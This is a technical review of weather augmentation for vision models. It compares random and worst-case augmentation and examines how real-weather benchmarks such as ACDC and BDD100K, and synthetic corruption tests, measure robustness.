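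A similar collapse in the earlier work by Robey and colleagues looks even more like an error. They trained ResNet-50 on 50 ImageNet classes and tested it on ImageNet-C:

| Accuracy on 50 classes (%) | Standard | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9 | 1.1 | 31.1 |
| Brightness | 26.9 | 0.6 | 53.0 |
| Contrast | 41.1 | 0.7 | 50.0 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| Frost | 16.3 | 29.5 | 36.0 |

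Random guessing among 50 classes would give 2% accuracy. It is hard to see how a network could score lower than that on brighter photographs and still beat MDA in fog, unless something went wrong in training or testing.

AugMix had comparable information when Martínez-Martínez and colleagues included the tested brightness change among its operations, and it reached 82.6% accuracy on the brightest images, ahead of MDA, MRT and MAT. Choosing the worst of several AugMix images raised accuracy only to 82.7%, but it lowered the calibration error from 7.8% to 5.8%.

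### Earlier results with the same three methods

Robey and colleagues had already compared the three methods on CURE-TSR and on two collections of real photographs, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and SVHN (house numbers). The generators learned from unlabelled training images of the test condition, so the comparison involved domain adaptation. MDA trained on three random draws of each image, MRT used ten draws, and MAT used ten steps.

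| Accuracy (%) | Standard | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE-TSR, added snow | 52.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| CURE-TSR, added haze | 57.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| CURE-TSR, added rain | 62.6 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| GTSRB, dark to bright | 40.3 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB, low to high contrast | 44.5 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| SVHN, dark to bright | 30.5 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 55.9 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |

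Across the three weather conditions, random draws from the generator raised average accuracy by 15.5 points over standard training. Replacing them with MAT's search added another 1.3 points. As in the later study, MAT beat random draws in rain but not in snow. The two studies share a dataset, a classifier design and a type of generator, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication.

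MRT stayed within 2.5 points of MDA in every row, which fits the weak selection in its pseudocode.

The generators also helped in weather more severe than the weather they were trained on. In one test, MRT with a generator trained on level-2 weather reached 70.7% in level-5 snow and 74.8% in level-5 rain, compared with 60.9% and 66.9% for standard training with labelled level-2 images. This test had no random arm, so it shows that the generator helped but not whether worst-case selection contributed.

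In an experiment closer to domain generalization, Robey and colleagues trained a snow generator on ImageNet and ImageNet-C pictures, then used it to train a classifier for CURE-TSR, whose snow comes from different software. MDA, which uses random draws, reached 62.2% accuracy, while the worst-case methods, MRT and MAT, both reached 59.4%. The gain over standard training fell from 22.5 points with the matching generator to 10.2. For real snow, where a developer may have no matching examples, the images used to train the generator could matter far more than whether its draws are random or worst-case.

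### More search does not reliably help

Robey and colleagues varied $k$ on the SVHN brightness test, using it for the number of random images per original in MDA, the number of draws in MRT and the number of gradient steps in MAT:

| $k$ | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| 5 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 75.6 |
| 10 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 75.7 |
| 20 | 80.3 | 83.2 | 79.9 |
| 50 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 76.3 |

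With $k = 1$, MDA and MRT are the same procedure, so the half-point difference between them roughly indicates the noise. MRT gained two points by $k = 20$. MAT did best with a single step and lost about six points with five or ten. Extra random images did not help MDA.

These accuracies are much higher than those for the same brightness change in the previous table, where MAT with ten steps reached 52.2%. The paper does not explain the difference, so comparisons between the two tables are unreliable.

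### Real changes in light

In the table of earlier results, only the four GTSRB and SVHN rows use unaltered photographs. Robey and colleagues sorted each collection by average pixel value or contrast, then trained on one end and tested on the other. The gap between random and worst-case selection was much larger on these photographs than in artificial weather. MAT beat MDA by 16.5 points on bright German signs and lost by 14 to 19 points in the other three tests. They conclude that random sampling, with or without keeping the hardest draw, generally worked better than gradient search.

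Martínez-Martínez and colleagues later repeated the comparison on SVHN, using one of Robey and colleagues' generators but making the bright test images with software. MAT reached 80.3% and MDA 78.4%. The 1.9-point lead is about twice its standard error over five runs, and MAT's results varied much less between runs. In the earlier comparison, on similar images, the same search was 17 points behind.

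The generator may explain some of these reversals. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes two properties a learned generator should have. For worst-case training, the allowed set must contain something close to each real change. For random augmentation, the real changes must also be likely under the sampling distribution. A generator can have the first property without the second, for example if it can produce a blizzard but almost always draws light snow.

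*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2019) tested this kind of imbalance with coloured digits and photographs of faces. When some variations were much more common than others in the generator's training data, worst-case selection gave higher accuracy than random draws from the same generator. Unlabelled weather photographs probably have a similar imbalance, since light rain is more common than a downpour. A worst-case search could find the rare settings, but so could a random method that drew them more often, which none of these experiments tested.

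## What real-weather test sets measure, and whether synthetic tests can replace them

Most of the comparisons so far used synthetic weather, and the tests on real photographs mainly involved changes in light or unfamiliar datasets. Several datasets contain photographs of real fog, rain, snow and darkness. These photographs often also come from a different camera, city or season than the training images, so a model's score on them doesn't measure the effect of weather alone.

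### ACDC changes the camera as well as the weather

ACDC is the most carefully controlled of these collections. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded several days of video from a car in Switzerland, mainly in towns, and chose 1,006 night frames and 1,000 each of fog, rain and snow. Each bad-weather drive took place in only one of the four conditions, so they could label the frames by drive. They kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. The task is segmentation, with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes.

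The annotators also worked from clear pictures of the same places, so the labels cover parts of the scene that are barely visible in the bad-weather photograph. A network can therefore be marked wrong in areas where a person looking at the same photograph could only guess, and no augmentation will fix all of those errors.

A single class can also move the average. DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network, scored 59.2 mIoU at night after training on ACDC's night images, but only 8.3 on trucks. Networks trained for the other three conditions averaged 66 on trucks in those conditions. A truck score of 66 at night would have raised the mIoU by three points.

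Sakaridis and colleagues argue that location plays no part in the drop in performance from Cityscapes to ACDC, since both datasets come from central Europe. But the two datasets use different cameras, and the camera's position varies within ACDC. The team mounted it in front of the windshield at night and in clear weather, but behind the windshield in fog, rain and snow, where the glass can add drops and reflections to the images. The snow images also show winter scenes, with snow on the ground.

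One of their experiments hints at how much these other differences matter. They trained DeepLabv3+ on each condition separately and tested it on all four:

| mIoU, by training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (clear) | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
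| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Compared with training on Cityscapes, training on fog images raised the fog score by 23.0 points, and training on rain images raised it by 19.5. Rain images may help a network handle fog because both conditions reduce contrast, but they were also taken with the same camera, through the same windshield and on the same Swiss roads as the fog images. Even training on night images, which look nothing like fog, raised the fog score by 12.8 points. An augmentation could therefore improve a network's ACDC score by preparing it for a different camera, without helping much with fog. Testing Cityscapes-trained networks on ACDC's clear-weather images would check this, but the original release has no labels for them.

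### BDD100K has a strong night test and a weak rain test

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is much larger and less controlled. It contains 100,000 40-second videos, which tens of thousands of drivers uploaded from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other populous parts of the United States. One frame of each video has boxes around ten kinds of object, along with tags for the weather (six options) and the time of day (three options).

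About as many videos show night as day. A test that trains on the day images and uses the night ones for testing keeps the source the same, since both come from the same pool of drivers. Yu and colleagues ran this test with Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, using 30,000 training images each time:

| AP, by training images | Day | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Other times | 25.9 | 25.3 |
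| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The detector trained on day images lost seven points outside daytime. Replacing its training images with real ones from those hours recovered only 1.7 points, and the random mix recovered 2.4. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from night scenes being harder to read or containing different objects, rather than from the detector's unfamiliarity with night. An augmentation that imitated night perfectly might gain only two or three points here, so a small gain on this test can be a large part of the possible improvement.

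The rain labels are less useful. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, point out that images tagged as rainy often show only wet roads. Their detector, trained on clear-weather images, had an AP of 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. AP was only 0.2 points lower in rain than in clear weather, so the rain test can hardly show whether an augmentation helps. They used 725 test images per condition because they had only that many rainy ones, and they could not test fog because the validation set contained only 13 foggy images.

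They also selected images by the weather tag alone, so the "clear" set includes images taken at night. If it has more night images than the rainy set, the comparison will understate the effect of rain. The mix of cities may also differ between the sets, since snow is common in New York and rare around San Francisco.

Another difference is that BDD100K's cameras sit inside the windshield, as *DA-RAW* (2023) notes. *DA-RAW* used an external camera to record rainy and snowy images for a separate test. The validation sets are small, with 677 rainy and 598 snowy images, and cover only three object classes.

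### The smaller collections

Some of BDD100K's images also have pixel labels, but Sakaridis and colleagues went through all 10,000 by hand and found only 1,346 that showed fog, night, rain or snow. They consider those labels unreliable, because the annotators treated unreadable areas like any others. Three other collections have better labels and even fewer images:

| Labelled images for segmentation | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
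|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1,000 | 1,006 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| BDD100K | 23 | 345 | 213 | 765 |
| Dark Zurich | 0 | 201 | 0 | 0 |
| Foggy Driving | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foggy Zurich | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of these three smaller sets covers a single condition, so the set an image comes from identifies its weather. All three use the Cityscapes classes, so they are convenient for testing networks trained on Cityscapes, but the camera and streets differ from those in Cityscapes as well as the weather. Dark Zurich, like ACDC, pairs its images with clear daytime views. Foggy Zurich has only 40 images, so the score for a rare class such as trains may depend on one or two scenes, and a difference of a point or two between augmentation methods means little.

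For detection, *DAWN* (Kenk and Hassaballah, 2020) provides 1,000 real traffic photographs with bounding boxes, taken on roads from city streets to freeways and sorted into fog, snow, rain and sandstorms. It has no clear-weather images, so *In Rain or Shine* (2022) took its baseline from COCO and PASCAL VOC, two general photograph collections. The difference between a model's scores on VOC and DAWN therefore reflects changes in scenes, cameras and object sizes as well as weather. DAWN is better suited to comparing two models in the same weather than to measuring how much the weather lowers accuracy.

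### The common detection benchmark is partly synthetic

Wu and Deng (2022), in *Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene via Cyclic-Disentangled Self-Distillation*, set the task of training a detector in one condition and testing it in several unseen ones. Their benchmark uses sunny daytime images for training and four other sets for testing: night-sunny, dusk-rainy, night-rainy and daytime-foggy. Only the night-sunny set consists entirely of unaltered photographs, though papers often describe all four simply as adverse weather.

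*Domain Similarity-Perceived Label Assignment for Domain Generalized Underwater Object Detection* (2024) lists 19,395 training images and 26,158 night-sunny test images, all from BDD100K. It also lists 3,775 foggy images from Foggy Cityscapes and the Adverse-Weather collection.

Foggy Cityscapes is synthetic. According to *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026), it combines Cityscapes photographs with depth maps and a physical model of fog. In the standard model of this kind, a pixel of colour $J$ at distance $d$ becomes

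$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + L\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $L$ is the colour of the fog and $\beta$ its density. *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives the three densities as 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which correspond to visibility of 600, 300 and 150 metres. At those distances, objects keep about 5% of their contrast. In the densest version, a car 50 metres away keeps 37%.

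Most of the foggy set appears to be synthetic. Foggy Cityscapes has 2,975 training and 500 validation images. If the benchmark uses one foggy version of each, they make up 92% of its 3,775 foggy images and leave exactly 300 for the other source.

This fog is more realistic than a uniform grey layer because it thickens with distance, but the dry roads, daytime shadows and unlit headlights of the original photograph remain. *Both Style and Fog Matter* (2022) criticizes earlier work for treating fog as the dominant cause of the gap between clear and real foggy scenes, and its method also addresses style.

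The foggy set also differs from the training set in country and camera. The training images show American roads, while the Cityscapes images come from Germany and neighbouring countries. Yu and colleagues found that this change alone causes segmentation networks to make mistakes on things as simple as sky and traffic signs. A detector's drop in performance from the sunny set to the foggy one therefore reflects the change of location and camera as well as the fog.

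The two rainy sets come from an earlier paper, *Vector-Decomposed Disentanglement for Domain-Invariant Object Detection* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021). It selected 3,501 dusk-rainy and 2,494 night-rainy images from BDD100K, then rendered them "to enlarge the gap" between training and test conditions. The dataset description does not explain what the rendering adds, but the images may have been rendered because BDD100K's rain is mild. The test images are real photographs with artificial changes, so a method's good performance on them may partly reflect how well it handles the rendering.

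Researchers still use the benchmark. *GIFT* (October 2026) reports a mean AP of 58.3 in fog and 65.9 in dusk rain, 1.8 and 1.3 points above the previous best method. These fog and rain gains are weaker evidence of performance in real conditions than the night-sunny results are.

### Three protocols that papers easily mix up

Domain generalization allows no images from the test conditions, and domain adaptation allows unlabelled ones. A third option is to train on labelled ones. Sakaridis and colleagues tested all three on ACDC with one architecture, DeepLabv2:

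| Bad-weather images used in training | mIoU on ACDC |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0 |
| Unlabelled ACDC images (eight methods) | 32.7 to 45.7 |
| 100 labelled ACDC images | 47.1 |
| 200 labelled ACDC images | 49.3 |
| 1,600 labelled ACDC images | 55.3 |

Six of the eight methods that used unlabelled images did worse than training on Cityscapes alone. The best, FDA, gained 7.7 points, but it averaged the predictions of three separately trained networks, which usually improves accuracy by itself. One hundred labelled images improved accuracy more than any of the eight methods did.

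Ordinary augmentation belongs in the first row, and the learned weather generators of Robey and colleagues usually belong in the second. *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions* also belongs in the second row. It adapts a detector with 17,961 BDD100K night images, so its night scores are not comparable with those from Wu and Deng's protocol, which allows no night images in training.

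Developers can also use target labels when they choose settings. A developer who picks an augmentation's strength on ACDC's public validation set is using target labels, although this draws far less information from them than training would. This matters particularly for worst-case augmentation, which adds settings such as the number of search steps and the limits on the search. If developers tune these extra settings on bad-weather images, the method gains an advantage over random augmentation that doesn't come from selecting hard images.

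Foundation models also make the first protocol less clear-cut. Their pretraining photographs probably include plenty of fog and snow, so "no target images" means only that the developer did not add any.

### How well synthetic scores predict scores on ACDC

Real-weather test sets are scarce and imperfect, so it would be useful to replace them with synthetic corruptions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works for segmentation in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They scored networks trained on Cityscapes on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relation.

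| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models overall, but not for every type of weather. The snow result is impressive, especially since they note that the synthetic snow looks quite different from real snow. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter rather than darker. The study has no matching pair of synthetic and real conditions for rain.

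Oddly, artificial frost, which overlays pictures of ice crystals, predicts scores in real fog better than artificial fog does, though this could be chance. The study covers 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) on Cityscapes. If each counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with real-fog scores is about 0 to 0.65 for artificial fog and 0.40 to 0.84 for artificial frost. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since many of the networks are different sizes of the same design.

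### Why this does not show that an augmentation's gain transfers

The networks in the study differ in architecture and backbone, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). They are not a comparison of augmentation methods. A better network tends to score higher on most tests, and this alone can produce a strong correlation between synthetic and real scores.

Synthetic and real-weather scores can correlate perfectly across networks even if gains from augmentation on synthetic tests don't transfer to real weather. Suppose four networks score 30, 40, 50 and 60 on synthetic corruptions and 25, 35, 45 and 55 on real weather. If retraining the second network with noisy images raises its synthetic score from 40 to 50, the line through the original four points predicts that its real-weather score will rise from 35 to 45. But it might rise only to 36, because the noise helped mainly with the benchmark's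 noise corruptions. To find out whether gains from augmentation transfer, researchers would have to keep the architecture fixed, vary the augmentation, and compare the changes in the two scores.

In a small example from Michaelis and colleagues, adding training images repainted in the style of random paintings raised their detector's AP by 5.0 points on synthetically corrupted Cityscapes images, but by only 0.4 to 1.0 points on BDD100K's rain, snow and night images.

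The correlation also does not guarantee that better networks do better in bad weather. HRNet scored higher than the older DeepLabv2 on Cityscapes (80.4 against 65.1) but lower on ACDC (35.3 against 38.0), although the two Cityscapes scores come from different parts of that dataset.

### Gains from augmentation shrink on unfamiliar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues did vary the augmentation, testing the networks on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-C̄, their benchmark of corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. They also tested networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as the architecture. The table shows how much each change lowered the error compared with an ordinary ResNet-50.

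| Change | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT (adversarially learned noise) | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |
| ResNeSt-50, another architecture | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer | 13.6 | 16.6 |

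Every gain from augmentation shrank, while both gains from a different network grew. This would make sense if a better network helps with corruptions in general and an augmentation helps mainly with corruptions that resemble it. The two networks also had their own training recipes, so architecture may not explain all of their gains. Still, the table shows why a correlation across architectures can be a poor guide to augmentation.

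The shrinkage changes some rankings. AugMix and Patch Gaussian were almost level on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was 4.2 points better on the new corruptions in ImageNet-C̄. ANT, which learns its noise adversarially, beat AugMix by 0.4 points on ImageNet-C but lost by 1.5 on ImageNet-C̄. The ANT comparison is loose because Mintun and colleagues used a public ANT network with different training settings, but it fits the earlier evidence that using a broad set of transformations matters more than searching hard within a narrow one.

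ImageNet-C̄ is synthetic too, and research on real photographs has been more favourable to synthetic tests. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) found that ImageNet-C tracked robustness on real blurry photographs. Mintun and colleagues note that Taori and colleagues reached a conflicting conclusion with other real and synthetic images, but suggest that both could be right, because gains should carry over when the real distortion resembles the synthetic one, but probably not otherwise.

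Under this explanation, blur is a favourable case because software can imitate camera shake fairly well by averaging shifted copies of a picture, which is close to what happens on the sensor. Fog and night are harder to imitate. The effect of fog depends on the distance to every object, and night changes the light sources, the shadows and the camera's noise. The weak fog and night correlations on ACDC fit this pattern, so the results on blurry photographs are weak evidence that synthetic fog or brightness tests can be used to choose between random and worst-case augmentation.

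## Random and simulated-weather augmentation tested on real images

Several teams have tested directly whether random or simulated-weather augmentation works in real weather, by training with it and testing on real photographs. None of them used a worst-case search, so their results are the baseline that worst-case training has to beat. Most of the gains are below three points.

### Painted copies help less on real photographs

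Michaelis and colleagues repainted each training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the textures and colours but keeps most outlines. This is random augmentation because the choice of painting does not depend on weather or the detector's errors. They trained Faster R-CNN on the original images, on the repainted copies, and on both together, with one repainted copy per original.

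| AP, by training images | Originals | Painted copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| Cityscapes, 15 synthetic corruptions | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, densest simulated fog | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
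| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |

Adding painted copies helped the detector even more in simulated fog than on the synthetic corruptions, but far less on the real photographs. This is partly because the detector had lost less accuracy on the real photographs to begin with. The corruptions had lowered its score by 24.2 points, and the painted copies recovered 21% of that loss. Snow had lowered it by 4.2 points and night by 8.5, and the copies recovered 14% and 12% of those losses. As a share of the loss, the gains on real photographs are a little over half the gain on the synthetic corruptions, while in points they are a fifth of it or less.

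The rain test could show little either way, since BDD100K's rain had barely lowered the detector's score.

The night result may be better than it looks, because real images from other hours raised the score of Yu and colleagues' daytime detector by only about two points. However, the two experiments used different training and test sets.

A detector trained only on the painted copies scored 2.5 points higher than the ordinary detector on the synthetic corruptions but 4.7 points lower on real night images. A developer who relied on the corruption score would have picked the worse detector for night driving.

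The combined training set is also twice as large as the original. Unless Michaelis and colleagues shortened the training to compensate, the detector had twice as many weight updates, which could explain some of the gain. However, the scores on clear and daytime images didn't rise, which makes longer training a less likely explanation.

In an earlier comparison by Gupta and colleagues, style transfer gave higher detection scores in real bad weather on BDD100K than either rule-based effects or a generative network, according to *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026).

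### Simple augmentations can interfere with each other

Developers usually combine several augmentations, and the combination can perform worse than its parts do alone. Schwonberg, El Bouazati and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Augmentation-based Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* with a factorial experiment, which tries every combination of a set of choices. They trained a segmentation network on Synthia, a set of computer-rendered street scenes, and tested it on Cityscapes photographs. Each augmentation altered a random half of the images.

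They first tried 17 augmentations one at a time, nearly all on top of random cropping. Cropping alone scored 35.4 mIoU, compared with 29.3 for shrinking the whole image to fit. Most additions to cropping changed the score by less than two points. Random fog scored 36.1, random rain 34.8 and random snow 34.5.

The factorial experiment tested all 32 combinations of five augmentations that had done well: Gaussian blur, random rain, elastic distortion, local contrast equalization, and cropping with random resizing. Elastic distortion combined with resized crops scored highest, at 37.8. Using all five together gave the lowest score, 31.9.

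Random rain was the most harmful of the five augmentations. In a regression on the results, its estimated effect without the other four was −1.1 points (p = 0.064). Rain tended to do more harm when combined with the others. Averaged over all 16 combinations of the other four, the published scores are 2.0 points lower with rain than without it.

The test images show clear weather, so the results are not evidence of how rain augmentation performs in rain. They do show that adding a weather effect can reduce performance, and that combining effects can reduce it further. All ten estimated interactions between pairs of effects were negative, although none was statistically significant at the 5% level.

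Schwonberg and colleagues also report two findings about learning rate that matter for every study in this section. When they varied the learning rate of a second network, a transformer, its Cityscapes score ranged from 34.4 to 42.5, a wider range than across all 32 augmentation combinations. Its Synthia score moved by less than two points, so a developer who tuned the learning rate on Synthia would hardly notice the difference.

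The choice of checkpoint had a similar effect. During training, researchers save the network at intervals and later report one of the saved versions. Picking the version that scored best on Cityscapes, instead of the one that scored best on Synthia, raised the reported result by up to 4.7 points. Researchers who pick a checkpoint using the bad-weather test images can therefore report a gain that a developer without those images wouldn't get.

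### Hand-made darkness on real night images

Simple operations did better on real night photographs. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, altered ACDC's clear-weather images to look like fog, rain, snow and night. They used fixed recipes with no search and no generative model. The night recipe has five steps:

1. Darken the sky with an overlay on the top half of the image.
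2. Reduce the colour saturation by 40%.
3. Shift the colours away from blue, towards red and green.
4. Lower the brightness evenly.
5. Apply a gamma correction, which turns a pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1 into $v^{2.3}$.

The last step darkens mid-tones much more than highlights. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.20 and 0.9 becomes 0.78, so a white wall stays fairly bright while the road goes dark. The recipe adds no headlights, lit windows or camera noise.

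The network was REIN, which adds small trainable parts to a frozen foundation model. Its baseline training data already included Cityscapes and ACDC's clear images, which now have labels. Every version of the network was therefore trained on ACDC's Swiss roads, which removes much of the uncertainty about them. Each score is an average over ten training runs.

| mIoU on ACDC | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
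|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| With hand-made weather | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| With hand-made and generated weather | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| With real bad-weather images | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 |

The hand-made images raised the night score by 2.8 points, about 65% of the gain from real bad-weather images. The corresponding shares were 23% in rain, 15% in snow and zero in fog. The night result is also the least confounded, because night was the only one of the four conditions in which ACDC's camera was outside the windshield, as it was in clear weather.

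One network trained on all four recipes, and the rain and snow recipes also darken the picture, so the night gain may come partly from the rain and snow images.

To generate images, Shapiro and colleagues rendered the same scenes in clear and bad weather with the CARLA driving simulator, trained an image-translation network mostly on those pairs, and used it to alter real clear-weather photographs. Adding these and other generated images to the hand-made ones raised the clear-weather score by 3.5 points but barely changed the bad-weather score.

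More realistic images therefore did not give better results here. Ruck and colleagues measured realism by asking three vision-language models whether altered ACDC photographs looked convincing. Images from the best generative editor passed about 3.6 times as often as those from the best rule-based library. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate and night was difficult, yet in the experiment above, crude hand-made weather helped most at night and not at all in fog.

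One reason may be that the baseline was already good in fog. Real bad-weather images could raise its fog score by only 2.1 points, so even a perfect fog simulator would have had little effect.

### How fog simulators use distance

The hand-made fog in that experiment consists of 2,000 semi-transparent blobs at random positions, plus faded colours, and takes no account of distance. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, use a version of the Foggy Cityscapes formula for the mist in their rain images. In compact form, the formula is

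$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $A$ is the colour of the fog, $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and the other symbols mean the same as before.

Suppose a dark car has a pixel value of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, the road beside it has a value of 110, and the fog has a value of 200. With the densest setting of Foggy Cityscapes, 0.02 per metre, the formula gives:

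| Distance | Share of light, $t$ | Car | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 1.00 | 50 | 110 | 60 |
| 10 metres | 0.82 | 77 | 126 | 49 |
| 50 metres | 0.37 | 145 | 167 | 22 |
| 150 metres | 0.05 | 193 | 196 | 3 |

The car is still obvious at 10 metres, but at 150 metres it differs from the road by three brightness levels, which sensor noise or image compression could easily hide. An overlay of even strength would reduce the brightness difference between car and road by the same factor at both distances.

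The program needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows, which a single photograph does not record. Developers estimate it from a pair of cameras or with a neural network trained to predict depth. Errors in the estimate can leave a clear patch in the middle of the fog. Drawing $\beta$ at random for each image gives sampled weather augmentation.

Ruck and colleagues report in their review that training on Foggy Cityscapes improved segmentation of real foggy scenes, but they do not say by how much.

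### Rain streaks beat a fuller imitation of rain

Rain changes an image in more ways than fog does. It adds streaks in the air, wet and reflective roads, puddles, grey skies and drops on the glass. In *A-BDD*, Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) tested several of these separately. They took 1,820 clear or overcast daytime photographs from BDD100K and made 35 altered versions of each, using seven effects at five strengths. They also made 15 versions with Albumentations, a common library of simpler effects.

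They started with a DeepLabv3 network trained on BDD100K. It scored 61.4 mIoU on that dataset and 50.7 on ACDC's rain images. For each of the 50 sets, they trained a copy of this network for 30 more epochs on the altered images alone. The table averages the published scores over the five strengths of each effect.

| Effect added to the training images | Average mIoU on ACDC rain | Range |
|---|---|---|
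| None (no further training) | 50.7 | |
| Rain streaks and grey sky | 51.8 | 51.4–52.1 |
| Wet road, some with drops on the lens | 51.1 | 50.7–51.6 |
| Sun glare and shadows | 51.0 | 50.7–51.3 |
| Grey sky | 50.9 | 50.3–51.2 |
| Puddles | 50.7 | 50.4–50.8 |
| Dense fog | 50.2 | 49.3–50.7 |
| Streaks, wet road, drops, fog and grey sky together | 49.9 | 48.4–50.8 |

The best single set, rain streaks at the second strength, reached 52.1 mIoU. Assion and colleagues describe this as a 2.8% improvement, which is 1.4 points. The best Albumentations set reached 51.3.

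The true gain is probably smaller. For every set, Assion and colleagues reported whichever of the 30 epochs scored best on the same ACDC rain images, which favours the further-trained networks over the starting one. They also did not train a control network for another 30 epochs on unaltered photographs.

The sun-glare sets can serve as a rough control because bright sun and hard shadows have little in common with rain. These sets scored 0.3 points above the starting network on average, which leaves a gain of about 0.8 points for the rain streaks. The advantage is consistent, since four of the five streak sets scored higher than every other set in A-BDD.

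Combining the rain effects gave the worst average, below that of the starting network. The score fell with each increase in the effects' strength, and the heaviest version lost 2.3 points. Similarly, in the traffic-sign results, training on moderate rain prepared networks for heavy rain better than training on heavy rain did, and combining all five augmentations on Cityscapes also did poorly. Unless the developer limited its range, a worst-case search over rain strength would tend to select the heavy settings that did badly here.

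Assion and colleagues suggest choosing training sets by how similar their images are to real rain images in a network's internal features. They measured similarity with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of two collections of images. Across the 35 sets, those closer to ACDC's rain images tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.77 between FID and score.

The measure seems more useful for rejecting bad sets than for finding the best one. The set with the heaviest combined rain had a distance of 182 and the lowest score. But the puddle sets, with distances of 118 to 128, scored about a point lower than the streak sets, whose distances were 121 to 128.

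### In one rain study, flips did most of the work

Hammam, Krishnaswami Sreedhar and colleagues compared simulated rain with a much simpler augmentation in *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024). They trained Faster R-CNN on 2,000 clear images from the Zenseact Open Dataset (ZOD), a European driving collection, and tested it on 1,000 clear and 1,000 rainy images from the same dataset.

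| Training | AP, clear | AP, rain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 24.5 | 22.1 | 2.4 |
| With horizontal flips | 25.7 | 23.3 | 2.4 |
| With flips and one rain version per image | 25.9 | 23.7 | 2.2 |
| With three rain versions per image, in the same batch | 26.3 | 23.9 | 2.4 |

The best method raised the detector's score in rain by 1.8 points, but mirroring the images, which doesn't imitate any weather, raised it by 1.2. The clear-weather score also rose by 1.8 points, so the gap between rain and clear weather stayed the same. More varied training seems to have made the detector better in general, which is plausible given that there were only 2,000 training images.

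The last method also processed four images for every one in ordinary training, and the comparison has no version with three more flips, crops or colour changes in place of the rain. As in BDD100K, the rain label covers everything from a downpour to a merely wet road.

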